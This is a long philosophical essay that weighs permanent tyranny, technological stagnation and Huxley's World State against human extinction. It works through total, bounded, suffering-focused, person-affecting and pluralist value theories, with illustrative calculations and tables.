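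A reader of *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, a shorter statement of the argument on the discussion site LessWrong, objected that designing new beings and altering one's own mind would make society less stable. That seems right if many parties use these techniques for different purposes, but a single regime that controlled them could forbid most of the experiments.

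In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson complains that MacAskill's account of lock-in mixes up an immortal power that takes over the world and prevents deviation with a decentralized competition that makes the fittest values the most common. Only a takeover would produce the regime Caplan fears, so evidence about how values settle down under competition does not show that a dictator could make values permanent.

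MacAskill allows that a dictator might give up power or reconsider, but he thinks serious reconsideration is less likely than in an open society because a dictator never has to hear opposing arguments. If a ruler never frees the people living under the regime, it makes no difference to them whether the ruler could have. These doubts are good reasons to think a permanent regime much less likely than a long one, but they do not show that permanence is impossible.

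### Ranking the regime against extinction

A regime that ruled 10 billion people for a million years would span 10¹⁰ × 10⁶ = 10¹⁶ person-years of life. Thorstad examines an estimate of humanity's future that uses the same population and period. The total view multiplies these person-years by their average wellbeing, measured here on a scale where full flourishing is 1.

If the average is +0.1, the regime is worth +10¹⁵, as much as ten trillion lives of a hundred years at full flourishing. If the average is −0.1, it is worth −10¹⁵, and an empty world would be better by that amount. The sign of the average determines whether the regime is better or worse than extinction, and its size and duration affect only by how much. This calculation assumes that distant years count as much as near ones. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley state this assumption in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, where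 they say that the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens.

A regime can contain terrible suffering and still have positive average welfare. Suppose most people live at +0.2 and the rest live in prison camps at −1. The average is above zero as long as the camps hold less than a sixth of the population. But a year of torture may be much worse than a year of flourishing is good. If life in the camps is at −5, the average is positive only if the camps hold fewer than one person in 26.

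### Shortfall from the best future

The regime and extinction both prevent a better future. Suppose that a free civilization could have spread into space and lived 10³⁰ person-years at an average of 0.8, for a total of 8 × 10²⁹. The figure of 10³⁰ is illustrative but not extravagant. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* estimates that about 10²² star systems are within reach, which works out to 100 million person-years per system, about as many as Earth's present population lives in four or five days.

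An outcome's shortfall is the value of the best future minus the value of the outcome.

| Outcome | Person-years | Average wellbeing | Value | Shortfall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Good future in space | 10³⁰ | 0.8 | 8 × 10²⁹ | 0 |
| Extinction | 0 | – | 0 | 8 × 10²⁹ |
| Earth-bound regime, mild | 10¹⁶ | +0.1 | 10¹⁵ | almost exactly 8 × 10²⁹ |
| Earth-bound regime, bad | 10¹⁶ | −0.1 | −10¹⁵ | almost exactly 8 × 10²⁹ |
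| Regime in space, mild | 10³⁰ | +0.1 | 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Regime in space, bad | 10³⁰ | −0.1 | −10²⁹ | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Regime in space, dreadful | 10³⁰ | −0.8 | −8 × 10²⁹ | 16 × 10²⁹ |

The shortfall from either Earth-bound regime differs from that of extinction by about one part in 800 trillion, which is why Bostrom could treat permanent tyranny and extinction alike in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). Forethought reports that he argued there that risk-neutral total utilitarians, who maximise the expected sum of wellbeing, should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". Existential risk includes both outcomes, and in each almost the entire loss is the good future that never happens.

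The break-even ratio for choosing a world order is therefore almost exactly 1. If both orders would otherwise lead to the same good future, the singleton is the better choice when its risk of permanent tyranny is lower than the multipolar world's risk of extinction. Suppose that unification accounts for the whole gap between Caplan's figures of 0.1 and 25 per cent, and that one in ten of the resulting regimes would be permanent. Unification would then add about 2.5 percentage points to the risk of permanent tyranny. Leaving aside temporary tyrannies, which do very little harm by comparison, it would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than that.

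The equivalence holds only when the regime's value is tiny compared with that of the future it replaces. If the good future is worth G and the regime is worth V, extinction loses G and the regime loses G − V, so the break-even ratio is G ÷ (G − V), which is close to 1 when V is very small compared with G. If the regime fills space, the ratio is about 1.14 at an average of +0.1, 0.89 at −0.1 and 0.5 at −0.8. The equivalence also fails if humanity would have stayed on Earth anyway. A good future of 10¹⁶ person-years at 0.8 is worth 8 × 10¹⁵, and a regime of the same size at −0.1 falls 9 × 10¹⁵ short of that, so the ratio is also 0.89.

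Caplan's stagnant state might well stay on Earth, since it would have no rivals to race into space. A regime built on AGI could expand much more easily. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. The spacecraft would carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base. So AGI, the technology most likely to make a regime permanent, could also make it enormous, and such a regime may be much better or much worse than extinction.

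Extinction might also lose less than the whole good future. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that, if humanity died out but most other mammals survived, another species would eventually rebuild civilization. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at around 50 per cent. These guesses imply about a 75 per cent chance that someone else would take our place. If their civilization would be as good as a free human one, extinction loses only a quarter of 8 × 10²⁹, or 2 × 10²⁹. A bad regime that occupied the same region and kept everyone else out would still lose 9 × 10²⁹, four and a half times as much. If the replacements would be worse than nothing, extinction would score below zero.

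Shortfalls are also a poor guide when the good future is no longer possible. If only the Earth-bound regime and extinction remain, they still differ by 10¹⁵. Someone who holds the total view can therefore have almost no preference about which of the two risks to reduce today, but care very much which outcome occurs if one or the other is certain to happen.

### The neutral level under oppression

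Whether the average is +0.1 or −0.1 depends on where the neutral level lies, and there is no agreed way to find it for people living under oppression. Forethought describes an experience as having zero wellbeing if one would be indifferent between having it and being unconscious. A prisoner would rather be unconscious during an interrogation. An office worker in a police state might feel the same about party meetings, but not about dinner with her family. If most people's lives were like hers, the average might be positive. It was probably negative for the victims of Mao's Great Leap Forward, which starved 30 million people to death. Totalitarian regimes could therefore be better or worse than extinction.

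Most people who live under terrible governments want to go on living, but this doesn't settle whether their lives are good. People also stay alive because they fear death, have children to look after or hope for liberation, which would never come under a permanent regime. A life can also be worth continuing without having been worth starting. The philosopher David Benatar thinks that no human life is worth starting and that it would be better if there were no more people. On his view, a permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction, but so would a free world. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, treats this as an extreme position, but he also reports that Derek Parfit asked whether the good in future history would outweigh the bad and only leaned towards yes. Philosophers disagree even about ordinary lives, so an average of 0.1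 in either direction is too close to zero to rely on.

It is just as hard to predict how a permanent regime would treat its subjects. People designed to endorse it might be happy, though whether happiness is enough for a good life is disputed. But MacAskill thinks people who seize absolute power are more likely than most to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that such a ruler might torture enemies for entertainment. Caplan notes that competition gives governments a reason to treat people well, because workers and capital may otherwise leave, but nobody can leave a world state. A ruler whose machines did all the work might have no use for 10 billion subjects. If he kept only a few, total wellbeing under the regime would be close to zero however well or badly they lived.

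Changing the neutral level also changes how bad extinction is. Suppose we have set it 0.2 too low. Correcting it lowers the average for the mild regime in space from +0.1 to −0.1, and for the good future from 0.8 to 0.6. The difference is still 0.7 per person-year, so the regime still falls 7 × 10²⁹ short of the good future. But extinction now loses a good future worth 6 × 10²⁹ instead of 8 × 10²⁹, so the break-even ratio falls from 1.14 to 0.86. If the correction were more than 0.8, even the good future would be worse than an empty world, as Benatar believes.

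## A comfortable world that stops advancing

On the total view, a free and happy society that never left Earth would fall almost as far short of the best future as an Earth-bound tyranny or extinction. Whether this shortfall counts as a catastrophe depends mainly on whether value can grow without limit.

### Permanent stagnation and its subtypes

In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), Bostrom lists permanent stagnation as one of four classes of existential catastrophe. Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which is close to the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. He divides the class into three types. The first is unrecovered collapse, which Ord treats as a separate class. In the second, recurrent collapse, humanity collapses and rebuilds in an endless cycle. In the third, plateauing, progress levels off far below maturity,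 perhaps somewhat above today's level, though life could still be very pleasant.

A singleton could create a plateau on purpose. For example, a peaceful world authority might decide that new inventions are too dangerous, freeze technology at its present level, and forbid anyone to settle space, but otherwise let people live as they like.

A world that stops advancing might, at best, match the numbers and happiness of the "Common-sense utopia" described in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*. In that utopia, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy. They may do almost anything that does not harm others, and they can choose among many cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, the Earth is a natural paradise, and animals suffer very little. The utopia itself is not stagnant, because science continues to advance and people may live beyond Earth if they choose. In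 this report, "the standstill" means a stagnant world that matches it in numbers and happiness.

### Value without a ceiling

In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that humanity could last hundreds of millions of years on Earth and hundreds of trillions among the stars. If the standstill lasts a hundred million years, it contains 10¹¹ people × 10⁸ years = 10¹⁹ person-years. At an average wellbeing of 0.8, it is worth 8 × 10¹⁸, which is 8,000 times as much as the mild Earth-bound regime in the previous section and vastly better than extinction. But it is only a hundred-billionth of the value of the good future in space, 8 × 10²⁹.

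In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) count 20 billion galaxies within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. They add that people in a small utopia might never notice this failure, since a bigger society would not make any of them better off.

*Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a critical review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, rejects the assumption that bigger is better. Total utilitarians can reply that they don't value size for its own sake. If one happy life makes the world better, they see no reason why the next should add less, as bounded views claim, because many others already exist.

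### Value with a ceiling

On what Forethought calls bounded total utilitarianism, we add up everyone's wellbeing and then apply a function that always increases but never passes a ceiling:

V = f(total wellbeing)

One such function is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(x) = (e²ˣ − 1) ÷ (e²ˣ + 1). It rises almost in a straight line near zero, then flattens out just below 1. Suppose the standstill has a total of 1 and the space-faring future a million.

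| Outcome | Total wellbeing | Share of best value, unbounded | Share of best value, bounded (tanh) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Extinction | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Standstill | 1 | 0.0001% | 76% |
| Space-faring future at half size | 500,000 | 50% | almost 100% |
| Space-faring future | 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% |

The outcomes rank in the same order on both views, but the gaps in value between them differ. On the unbounded view, the standstill loses all but a millionth of the possible value, so the break-even ratio is almost exactly 1. On the bounded view, it loses only 24 per cent, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.24, or about 4.2. A world authority that might freeze progress would then be the better choice even if a permanent freeze were four times as likely as extinction in a multipolar world. On the bounded view, the standstill also would not count as an existential catastrophe under either of the thresholds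 Greaves considers, because it destroys much less than half of the future's value.

The figure of 76 per cent depends on where the curve bends. If the standstill's total were 0.01 on this scale, it would reach only 1 per cent of the best value, and if it were 3, it would reach 99.5 per cent. Forethought points out that most surviving futures count as nearly ideal only if the ceiling falls within a fairly narrow range. It must be low enough for those futures to come close to it, but high enough that the world is not close already. If the world were already close, there would be little left to gain from a long future.

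### Gambling a utopia against extinction

The main argument for a ceiling is an intuition about gambles. Forethought asks whether any future could be so good that we should give up a guaranteed Common-sense utopia for a 0.1 per cent chance of that future and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless near-term extinction. Going by common-sense intuitions, it answers no. On the unbounded view with the totals above, the gamble is worth 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 and the utopia 1, so we should gamble. With tanh, the gamble is worth 0.001 and the utopia 0.76, so we should keep the utopia.

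The test is relevant to the ceiling because Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define how much better one future is than another. One future is twice as good as a second if a 50–50 gamble between the first and extinction is as good as a guarantee of the second. So anyone who would refuse the 0.1 per cent gamble whatever the prize must hold that no future is a thousand times as good as the utopia.

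People might also refuse the gamble for reasons unrelated to a ceiling on value. Extinction in the near term would kill everyone now alive, and some may not want to stake those lives on a larger civilization. *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a LessWrong summary of Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay, largely avoids this problem by putting the extinction a few hundred years away. It also asks about a 10 per cent chance of the better future. Someone who still refuses is making the stronger claim that no future is even ten times as good as the utopia.

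But an intuition about a million utopias is hard to trust, because when we try to picture a million happy planets, we may picture much the same thing as when we picture one. The intuition is still some evidence, because the unbounded view implies that we should make the same trade at far worse odds. If a future were a billion times as good as the utopia, a one in a hundred million chance of it would be enough to justify the trade. Philosophers call being willing to stake everything on tiny chances of enormous value "fanaticism", and a low enough ceiling on value prevents it.

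### The price of a ceiling

If value has a ceiling, the value of what we do depends on people we could never affect. If distant alien civilizations have a total wellbeing of 10 on the tanh scale, value is so close to the ceiling that even humanity's space-faring future adds only about four billionths of the maximum. Forethought finds it absurd that the best thing to do today should depend on alien or ancient societies.

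Forethought also argues that in a large universe, a bounded view may recommend much the same as an unbounded one. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, and humanity's contribution to a vast universe is a very short stretch. With the function x ÷ (1 + x), which also has a ceiling of 1, the standstill reaches half of the best possible value if humanity is alone. If aliens already contribute a total of a billion, the standstill adds only about a millionth of what the space-faring future would add, just as on the unbounded view. This result does not hold for every curve. Tanh flattens so fast that the standstill would still add 86 per cent as much as the space-faring future, although both amounts would be minute.

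One way to avoid the problem of aliens is to cap the value of the difference humanity makes rather than the value of the universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such views violate stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Someone with this view might therefore choose an option that is worse for the universe by that test because it does better on the difference humanity makes.

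Bad futures are a further problem for tanh, which has a floor as well as a ceiling. A hell with a total of −3 scores −0.995, and one ten times as large scores almost exactly −1. On this scoring, it would be worth making the hell ten times as large for a 1 per cent chance of ending it. Forethought finds it at least fairly plausible that a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, so that badness has no floor. But a view with a ceiling and no floor is extremely pessimistic. If someone used all of the roughly 10²² star systems within reach to produce misery, the result would be over 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. A chance of more than one in 10²² of that outcome would make humanity's survival bad in expectation.

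This pessimism gives the standstill an advantage that neither paper discusses. A civilization that never leaves Earth can't spread misery across 10²² star systems. If the value of a future has an upper limit but no lower limit, an authority that forbids expansion gives up perhaps a quarter of the possible value but removes by far the largest possible harm. On that view, the standstill may be better than a free future in space.

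The same can happen even with a floor if we apply the function to good and bad separately and then subtract. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this the more natural method. A space-faring future with a million units of good and one unit of bad scores about 1 − 0.76 = 0.24. A standstill with one unit of good and the same proportion of bad scores about 0.76. The larger future scores lower because the ceiling limits how much its extra good can add, while its extra bad still subtracts a lot.

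Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the function avoids this, since 999,999 still scores almost 1, but it has a strange consequence. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a million galaxies of good that exactly balance a million galaxies of bad, for a total of zero, the same as extinction. Under this method, adding one Common-sense utopia around a single star would make the future nearly ideal.

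None of this shows that value has no ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest a way to act under that uncertainty. On a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1, they give Common-sense utopia illustrative scores of 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded views. Averaging the three with equal weight gives about 0.53, and a break-even ratio of about 2.1. But they think every view shouldn't be given the same distance between extinction and the best future. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Under this method, that discovery would have cut the weight of the unbounded view by a factor of a billion. Under the methods they find more plausible, the unbounded view gets more weight, so the utopia would score below 0.53.

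### Views that need not regret the lost expansion

Suppose one life in a million is wretched. Among its 10¹⁷ hundred-year lives, the standstill would contain a hundred billion wretched ones, and the good future in space would contain 10²² wretched lives. If preventing misery has absolute priority, the standstill is worse than an empty world but far better than expansion. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that on some suffering-focused views, settling other star systems under any arrangement might be a moral catastrophe, and the best outcome might be to keep most of the cosmos as a nature reserve.

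People with more moderate suffering-focused views may regret the loss. If happy lives are at +0.8, wretched ones are at −5, and suffering counts a thousand times as much as happiness, the weighted average is still about +0.795. The standstill is then very good, and a future in space with the same proportions is much better. They would welcome the ban on settlement only if they expected misery to be much more common in space, for instance because distant rulers could mistreat people with nobody to stop them.

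On person-affecting views, the people who would have lived in other galaxies lose nothing, because they never exist. MacAskill disputes this in the 80,000 Hours interview. It would clearly be wrong to create someone who would live for ten years in extreme torture, and he asks why we should not similarly count it as a loss if nobody gets to live a wonderful life. Those who accept an asymmetry between the two cases answer that a tortured person has a complaint against whoever created them, whereas nobody exists to complain of not having been created.

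The standstill could still harm people who are already alive, because it might deprive them of better medicine. Suppose each of them would lose forty good years to extinction and the equivalent of two to the standstill. Extinction would then be twenty times as bad, and the break-even ratio would be 20. But if continued progress would soon have let everyone live a thousand years longer, each person would lose 1,040 years to extinction and 1,000 to the standstill, and the ratio would fall to 1.04. People who hold person-affecting views can therefore consider a standstill almost as bad as extinction, even if they don't care about the galaxies humanity would never settle.

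Pluralists may care about humanity itself as well as the number of happy lives. Mogensen describes the view that humanity is an existing thing of value, which we have reason to conserve. The standstill would conserve it, whereas humanity might not survive in descendants who spread through space and became radically alien. Pluralists who prize discovery and achievement would find the standstill harder to accept.

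*Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the EA Forum, suggests discussing extinction and collapse separately from plateauing, because many more moral theories give reasons to fear the first two.

### Whether a standstill can last

So far this section has assumed that the standstill lasts a hundred million years. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), however, MacAskill argues that stagnation is dangerous because a civilization may get stuck at a level where it can destroy itself but cannot yet protect itself. If progress had stopped in the 1920s, for example, people would have gone on burning fossil fuels without developing clean alternatives.

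*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) turns this into an economic model. If any risky technology already exists, stopping is not safe, and further progress can lower the risk by bringing protective technologies sooner and by making people richer, and so more willing to pay for safety. An earlier version (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024) explains that richer people are more willing because extra consumption matters less to them and they have a better future to protect. It adds that faster progress means less time at each dangerous level of technology.

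The model distinguishes state risk, which a civilization faces for as long as it stays at a given level, from transition risk, which comes from trying new things. Trammell and Aschenbrenner grant that permanent stagnation can lower transition risk by avoiding advanced experiments altogether (reprinted in *Strategy*, a 2026 commentary on the paper). But if there is any state risk, the growth rate that minimises total risk is above zero.

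Even a small state risk removes almost all of the standstill's value. At 1 per cent per century, humanity lasts ten thousand years on average. On a scale where a hundred million years of utopia total 1, ten thousand years total 0.0001, and the tanh of 0.0001 is also about 0.0001. The standstill's score on the bounded view therefore falls from 76 per cent of the best possible value to about 0.01 per cent.

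Progress can still be more dangerous than stagnation for a long time. If reaching a safe level of technology took five centuries, with a 1 per cent state risk per century and a further 20 per cent risk overall from the new inventions, the total risk would be about 24 per cent. Freezing technology at a risk of 1 per cent per century would be safer for about the first 2,700 years and more dangerous after that. If the present risk were only 0.01 per cent per century, the freeze would remain safer for over 200,000 years. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, an EA Forum discussion, objects that stagnation might be better if the risk is low today and would climb to a very high peak.

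There may also be no safe level to reach. In a 2020 version of the paper, Aschenbrenner warned that even a short stagnation could greatly shorten humanity's future. But he added that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish quickly. In that case, a freeze would not sacrifice a safe future in space.

A world authority could lower state risk by disarming every country and monitoring the laboratories that could make new pathogens, but it could never stop monitoring them. If it had frozen technology, it would also have to face every new disease, asteroid and volcanic winter with the defences it had when the freeze began.

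The authority could instead make the freeze temporary. Forethought recommends a temporary ban on settling space or claiming its resources, and clauses requiring major international laws to be reapproved periodically. At a state risk of 1 per cent per century, a thousand-year pause carries nearly a 10 per cent risk of extinction. On the unbounded view, the delay loses almost no value if the future in space could last trillions of years, so the pause is worthwhile if it makes the later transition safer by more than that 10 per cent. A permanent ban would be worthwhile only if its benefits made up for losing the whole future in space.

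## A contented world without freedom: Huxley's Brave New World

The authority that enforced the standstill could have left people free in everything except invention and the settling of space. Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) describes a world government, the World State, that also holds science back, but shapes its subjects from before birth to want the lives it has planned for them. They are healthy, safe and cheerful, and hardly any of them would change anything. Most readers still think something has gone badly wrong, so the World State is a hard case for any view on which only felt wellbeing counts.

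### World control or destruction

Ten World Controllers govern the World State together, which makes it a singleton. One of them, Mustapha Mond, tells a group of students that it began after a nine-year war with anthrax bombs and poison gas, when people faced a choice between "World Control and destruction". Huxley described a similar choice in a foreword written after Hiroshima. Unless people decentralised power and used science to produce free individuals, he expected either a number of militarised totalitarian states, whose atomic wars would probably destroy civilization, or a single totalitarian world state that would develop into the "welfare-tyranny" of his novel. He did not say which he thought worse.

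The Controllers tried force first. They machine-gunned eight hundred people who had gone back to the simple life instead of consuming their quota of goods, and they gassed two thousand lovers of the old culture at the British Museum. Then they turned to slower methods, which worked better. They now grow babies in bottles, sort them into castes from clever Alphas to Epsilons fit only for simple labour, and repeat slogans to them in their sleep tens of thousands of times. A pleasant drug called soma relieves any remaining distress. This world is a desired dystopia in Ord's classification.

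Caplan thought that totalitarian regimes end when their officials lose faith. Mond has little faith in the official doctrines. As a young physicist he did forbidden research, and he chose a place on the Controllers' Council over exile on an island where he could have continued it. He defends the system because he thinks other people's happiness matters more than his own interest in truth. The novel suggests a reason why such a regime might last, though fiction isn't evidence that it would. Officials who reject a brutal regime's doctrines can see the harm it does, but officials who doubt a pleasant regime's doctrines may still think that reform would make people miserable.

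### The score if only feelings count

Hedonists about wellbeing believe that how well a life goes depends only on how it feels to the person living it. The World State has two billion inhabitants, which amounts to 2 × 10¹⁵ person-years over a million years. If their average wellbeing is +0.6, the total is 1.2 × 10¹⁵, so a hedonist who holds the total view must rank the World State well above extinction. They must also rank it slightly above the mild Earth-bound tyranny considered earlier, even though that tyranny has five times as many subjects.

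How severe a failure the World State is depends on what it replaces.

| Free future that the World State replaces | Value of that future | Value lost to the World State | Break-even ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same population on Earth, average +0.8 | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 0.4 × 10¹⁵ | 4 |
| Same population on Earth, average +0.4 | 0.8 × 10¹⁵ | None (a gain of 0.4 × 10¹⁵) | No limit |
| Good future in space | 8 × 10²⁹ | Almost exactly 8 × 10²⁹ | Almost exactly 1 |

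The case with an average of +0.4 is the awkward one for hedonists, because a free society with ordinary amounts of illness, heartbreak and boredom might well feel worse to live in than the World State. If so, a hedonist who expects humanity to stay on Earth has to call the World State a success that would have been worth founding even if there had been no war to prevent.

The World State's citizens may not be as happy as Mond claims. He tells his visitors about an experiment in which the whole of Ireland worked a four-hour day, and the extra leisure led only to unrest and a large increase in the consumption of soma. That people needed a drug to get through three and a half extra hours of leisure suggests they were not very happy. This is a good reason to distrust any ruler who says his subjects are content. But this doubt does not help the hedonist, because we can imagine a version of the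 World State in which everyone is as happy as Mond says.

The World State also does well on most suffering-focused views. Its citizens are never ill and do not fear death, and very few of them are wretched. If preventing misery has absolute priority, even those few make it worse than an empty world, but it is still better than almost any free society of the same size. On person-affecting views, the people alive when it is founded lose their families, their religion and their books, but extinction would kill them. Later citizens enjoy their lives and would not otherwise have existed. An Epsilon has a complaint if the technicians stunted an embryo that could have become an Alpha, since he would have been better off in a world with better technicians, but the World State is still no worse for him than extinction.

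### What a pluralist thinks is missing

John, whom the citizens call the Savage, grew up on a reservation reading Shakespeare. He tells Mond that *Othello* is better than the films the citizens watch, and Mond agrees. Mond accepts that art and truth are valuable, but he thinks that happiness and stability are worth more and that people cannot have both. A pluralist can accept that several things matter and still think that Mond has weighed them wrongly.

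Autonomy is the most obvious loss. The state decides what its citizens will want and then lets them do it, and Mond compares an Epsilon's conditioning to rails he has to run along. The citizens are also ignorant, because the Controllers have suppressed all books from before their own era, closed the museums and blown up historical monuments, and have reduced science to a set of recipes that nobody may question. Families and deep attachments have gone too. When a young woman has seen only one man for four months, her friend warns her, because the authorities object to anything intense. There is also little to achieve. Mond says that a well-organised society has no need of nobility or heroism, and the talented writer Helmholtz Watson finds that he has nothing to say.

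These losses are also a problem for the theory that wellbeing consists in getting what one wants. In Mond's words, "they get what they want, and they never want what they can't get". Someone who holds this theory could count only the desires people would have if they were well informed and nobody had manipulated them. But everyone's desires come partly from their upbringing. Mond makes this point when he says that each of us goes through life inside a bottle, and that an Alpha's is just larger. The best answer is that a good upbringing leaves people able to question it later, while the World State designs most of its subjects so that they can't.

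Hedonists can reply that readers who recoil from the World State may be imagining themselves in it with the desires they have now. They would be miserable there, but the citizens have different desires. Mond adds that contentment always looks squalid beside a struggle against misfortune, which is more exciting to read about than to live through. When the Savage claims the right to be unhappy, Mond points out that this includes the right to have cancer, go hungry and live in fear of what may happen tomorrow.

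The novel makes the choice between happiness and freedom starker than it needs to be. In his foreword, Huxley said the book's most serious defect was that the Savage can choose only between the World State and a primitive village. If he rewrote the story, he would add a community of exiles who cooperate freely and make technology serve them. People can have hospitals without giving up their freedom. This is a reason to prefer a free society to the World State, but it does not help when the only alternative to the World State is extinction.

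### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick used a thought experiment to ask whether anything matters to us besides how our lives feel. He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, but it would seem to you that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought you should not plug in for life, because we want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in contact with a reality that people did not invent. If it is reasonable to refuse, then how our lives feel is not all that matters.

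People may also refuse because they dislike giving up the life they know. To test this, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people in 2010 to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave it for their real life. If people cared strongly about reality, nearly all of them should have chosen to leave, but around half wanted to stay when they knew nothing about the life outside. The result weakens Nozick's argument, but it does not help hedonism much, because someone who cared only about how life feels would have had no reason to leave a pleasant machine for an unknown life.

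Unlike people in Nozick's experience machine, citizens of the World State have real jobs and real companions, and apart from soma there is little illusion in their daily lives. If the thought experiment works, it supports the pluralist's complaints about truth and achievement better than the complaint about autonomy, because Nozick lets people choose freely whether to plug in. To test autonomy, we could imagine that somebody plugs in a newborn and adjusts her brain so that she will never want to leave. Many people would find this much worse than an adult's decision to plug in, even if both lives felt the same.

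Nozick's question also compares the machine with an ordinary life. For a comparison closer to extinction, suppose that your only options are the machine and a painless death tonight. Someone who would not exchange her ordinary life for the machine might still choose it over death, because she thinks a life of pleasant illusion lacks something important but is better than nothing. Someone else might prefer to die, because he thinks pleasure is worthless without contact with reality. Pluralists can disagree in the same way about whether the World State is better than extinction.

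### Adding up separate goods

The simplest pluralist method is to score each good separately and add up the scores. Suppose a good free future is worth 100 points, 40 for happiness and 60 for other goods. The World State is just as happy, so it gets the same 40 points for happiness. Its score on the other goods depends on whether we treat their loss as the mere absence of something good or as something bad in itself.

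| Good | Good free future | World State, if the losses are absences | World State, if the losses are harms | Extinction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Happiness | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Freedom | 20 | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| Knowledge | 15 | 5 | −10 | 0 |
| Attachment | 15 | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Achievement | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 5 | 0 |

The weights are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them. If the losses are absences, the World State cannot score below extinction, because an empty world has none of these goods either. Its total of 50 gives a break-even ratio of 2. If the losses are harms, the World State can score below extinction, because nobody in an empty world is enslaved or deceived. In the table it scores just above extinction, with a break-even ratio of about 1.05. If its citizens were only three-quarters as happy, it would lose 10 points and fall to −5. A pluralist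 who adds up goods will therefore usually rank the World State above extinction, unless she thinks manipulating people is bad enough to outweigh all their happiness.

### Treating liberty as a threshold

Other pluralists think that some goods should not be traded for any amount of others. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls gave basic liberties this kind of priority. He thought that a society should not give them up for greater wealth, at least once it is developed enough for people to use them. However, Rawls was comparing ways of organising a society, and an empty world has no society. To extend his idea to extinction, we have to decide how it applies to an empty world, and the ranking depends on exactly how we word the rule.

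If a world in which people lack basic liberty is worse than nothing, however happy they are, then extinction is better than the World State. Jaspers came close to this position when he refused to put survival above freedom. If instead a world with more free people is always better than one with fewer, the World State and an empty world tie on liberty because neither has any free people, and the citizens' happiness puts the World State ahead. A pluralist might also say that happiness has no value without liberty, in which case the World State has zero value and ties with extinction.

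Only the first of these rules ranks extinction above the World State, and it has implausible consequences. Most people who have ever lived were serfs, slaves, or the subjects of rulers they could not remove. If every world without basic liberty is worse than nothing, then an empty Earth would have been better than the actual one for most of history. A defender can avoid this by applying the rule only to worlds that can never become free. A medieval serf could resent his lord, and his descendants might be free, but under a permanent World State nobody's descendants ever would be. The rule is therefore most plausible when applied to permanent regimes.

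Absolute priority also causes trouble under risk. If no amount of anything else can compensate for the World State, then a singleton with a one in a billion chance of turning into it is worse than a multipolar world that is almost certain to destroy itself. Hardly anyone would accept this. We could avoid it by making the penalty for lost liberty very large but finite. If freedom scored −100 in the harms column above instead of −20, the World State's total would be −75 and the break-even ratio about 0.57. But then we would just be adding up goods again, with more weight on freedom.

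### What extinction destroys besides wellbeing

So far an empty world has scored zero on everything. Some pluralists think this misses part of what is bad about extinction, because people alive now and people who lived in the past have a stake in others coming after them.

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks us to imagine that we will live out our normal lives but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after our death. He thinks that we would be dismayed and that much of what we do would come to seem pointless. For example, there would be little reason to start looking for a cure for cancer if finding one would take a century. He thinks we would react similarly if nobody died early but humanity became infertile, so the dismay is not only about the violent deaths of people we love. He concludes that the value of many of our projects depends on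 other people living after us.

In a variant of the story, a permanent World State takes over thirty days after our death and nobody is killed. The cancer researcher would have no reason to despair, since her successors would welcome a cure. A historian or a composer would have nearly as much reason to despair as in the original, because nobody would ever read the history or play the music. Parents who hoped their family would continue would be disappointed too. Scheffler's argument is therefore a reason to fear the World State as well as extinction, and its strength depends on what one is trying to pass on.

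Johann Frick argues in "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017) that humanity is valuable in itself, as a species whose members can reason, respond to moral considerations, make art and investigate the world. The right response to something valuable in itself is often to preserve it. This gives us a reason to ensure that future generations exist, without committing us to creating as many happy people as possible. On this view, a world of 2 billion people may preserve humanity just as well as a world of 200 billion.

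It is less clear that the World State preserves what Frick values. Its population is biologically human, but Mond says the ideal society is like an iceberg, with eight-ninths of the people below the waterline. The state breeds and conditions these people so that they barely have the capacities that make humanity special. The remaining ninth would number about 220 million, and some of them can still reason and create, though the state lets them do little of either. The World State therefore preserves what Frick values if it is enough for some people to have these capacities, but mostly fails to if people must also exercise them.

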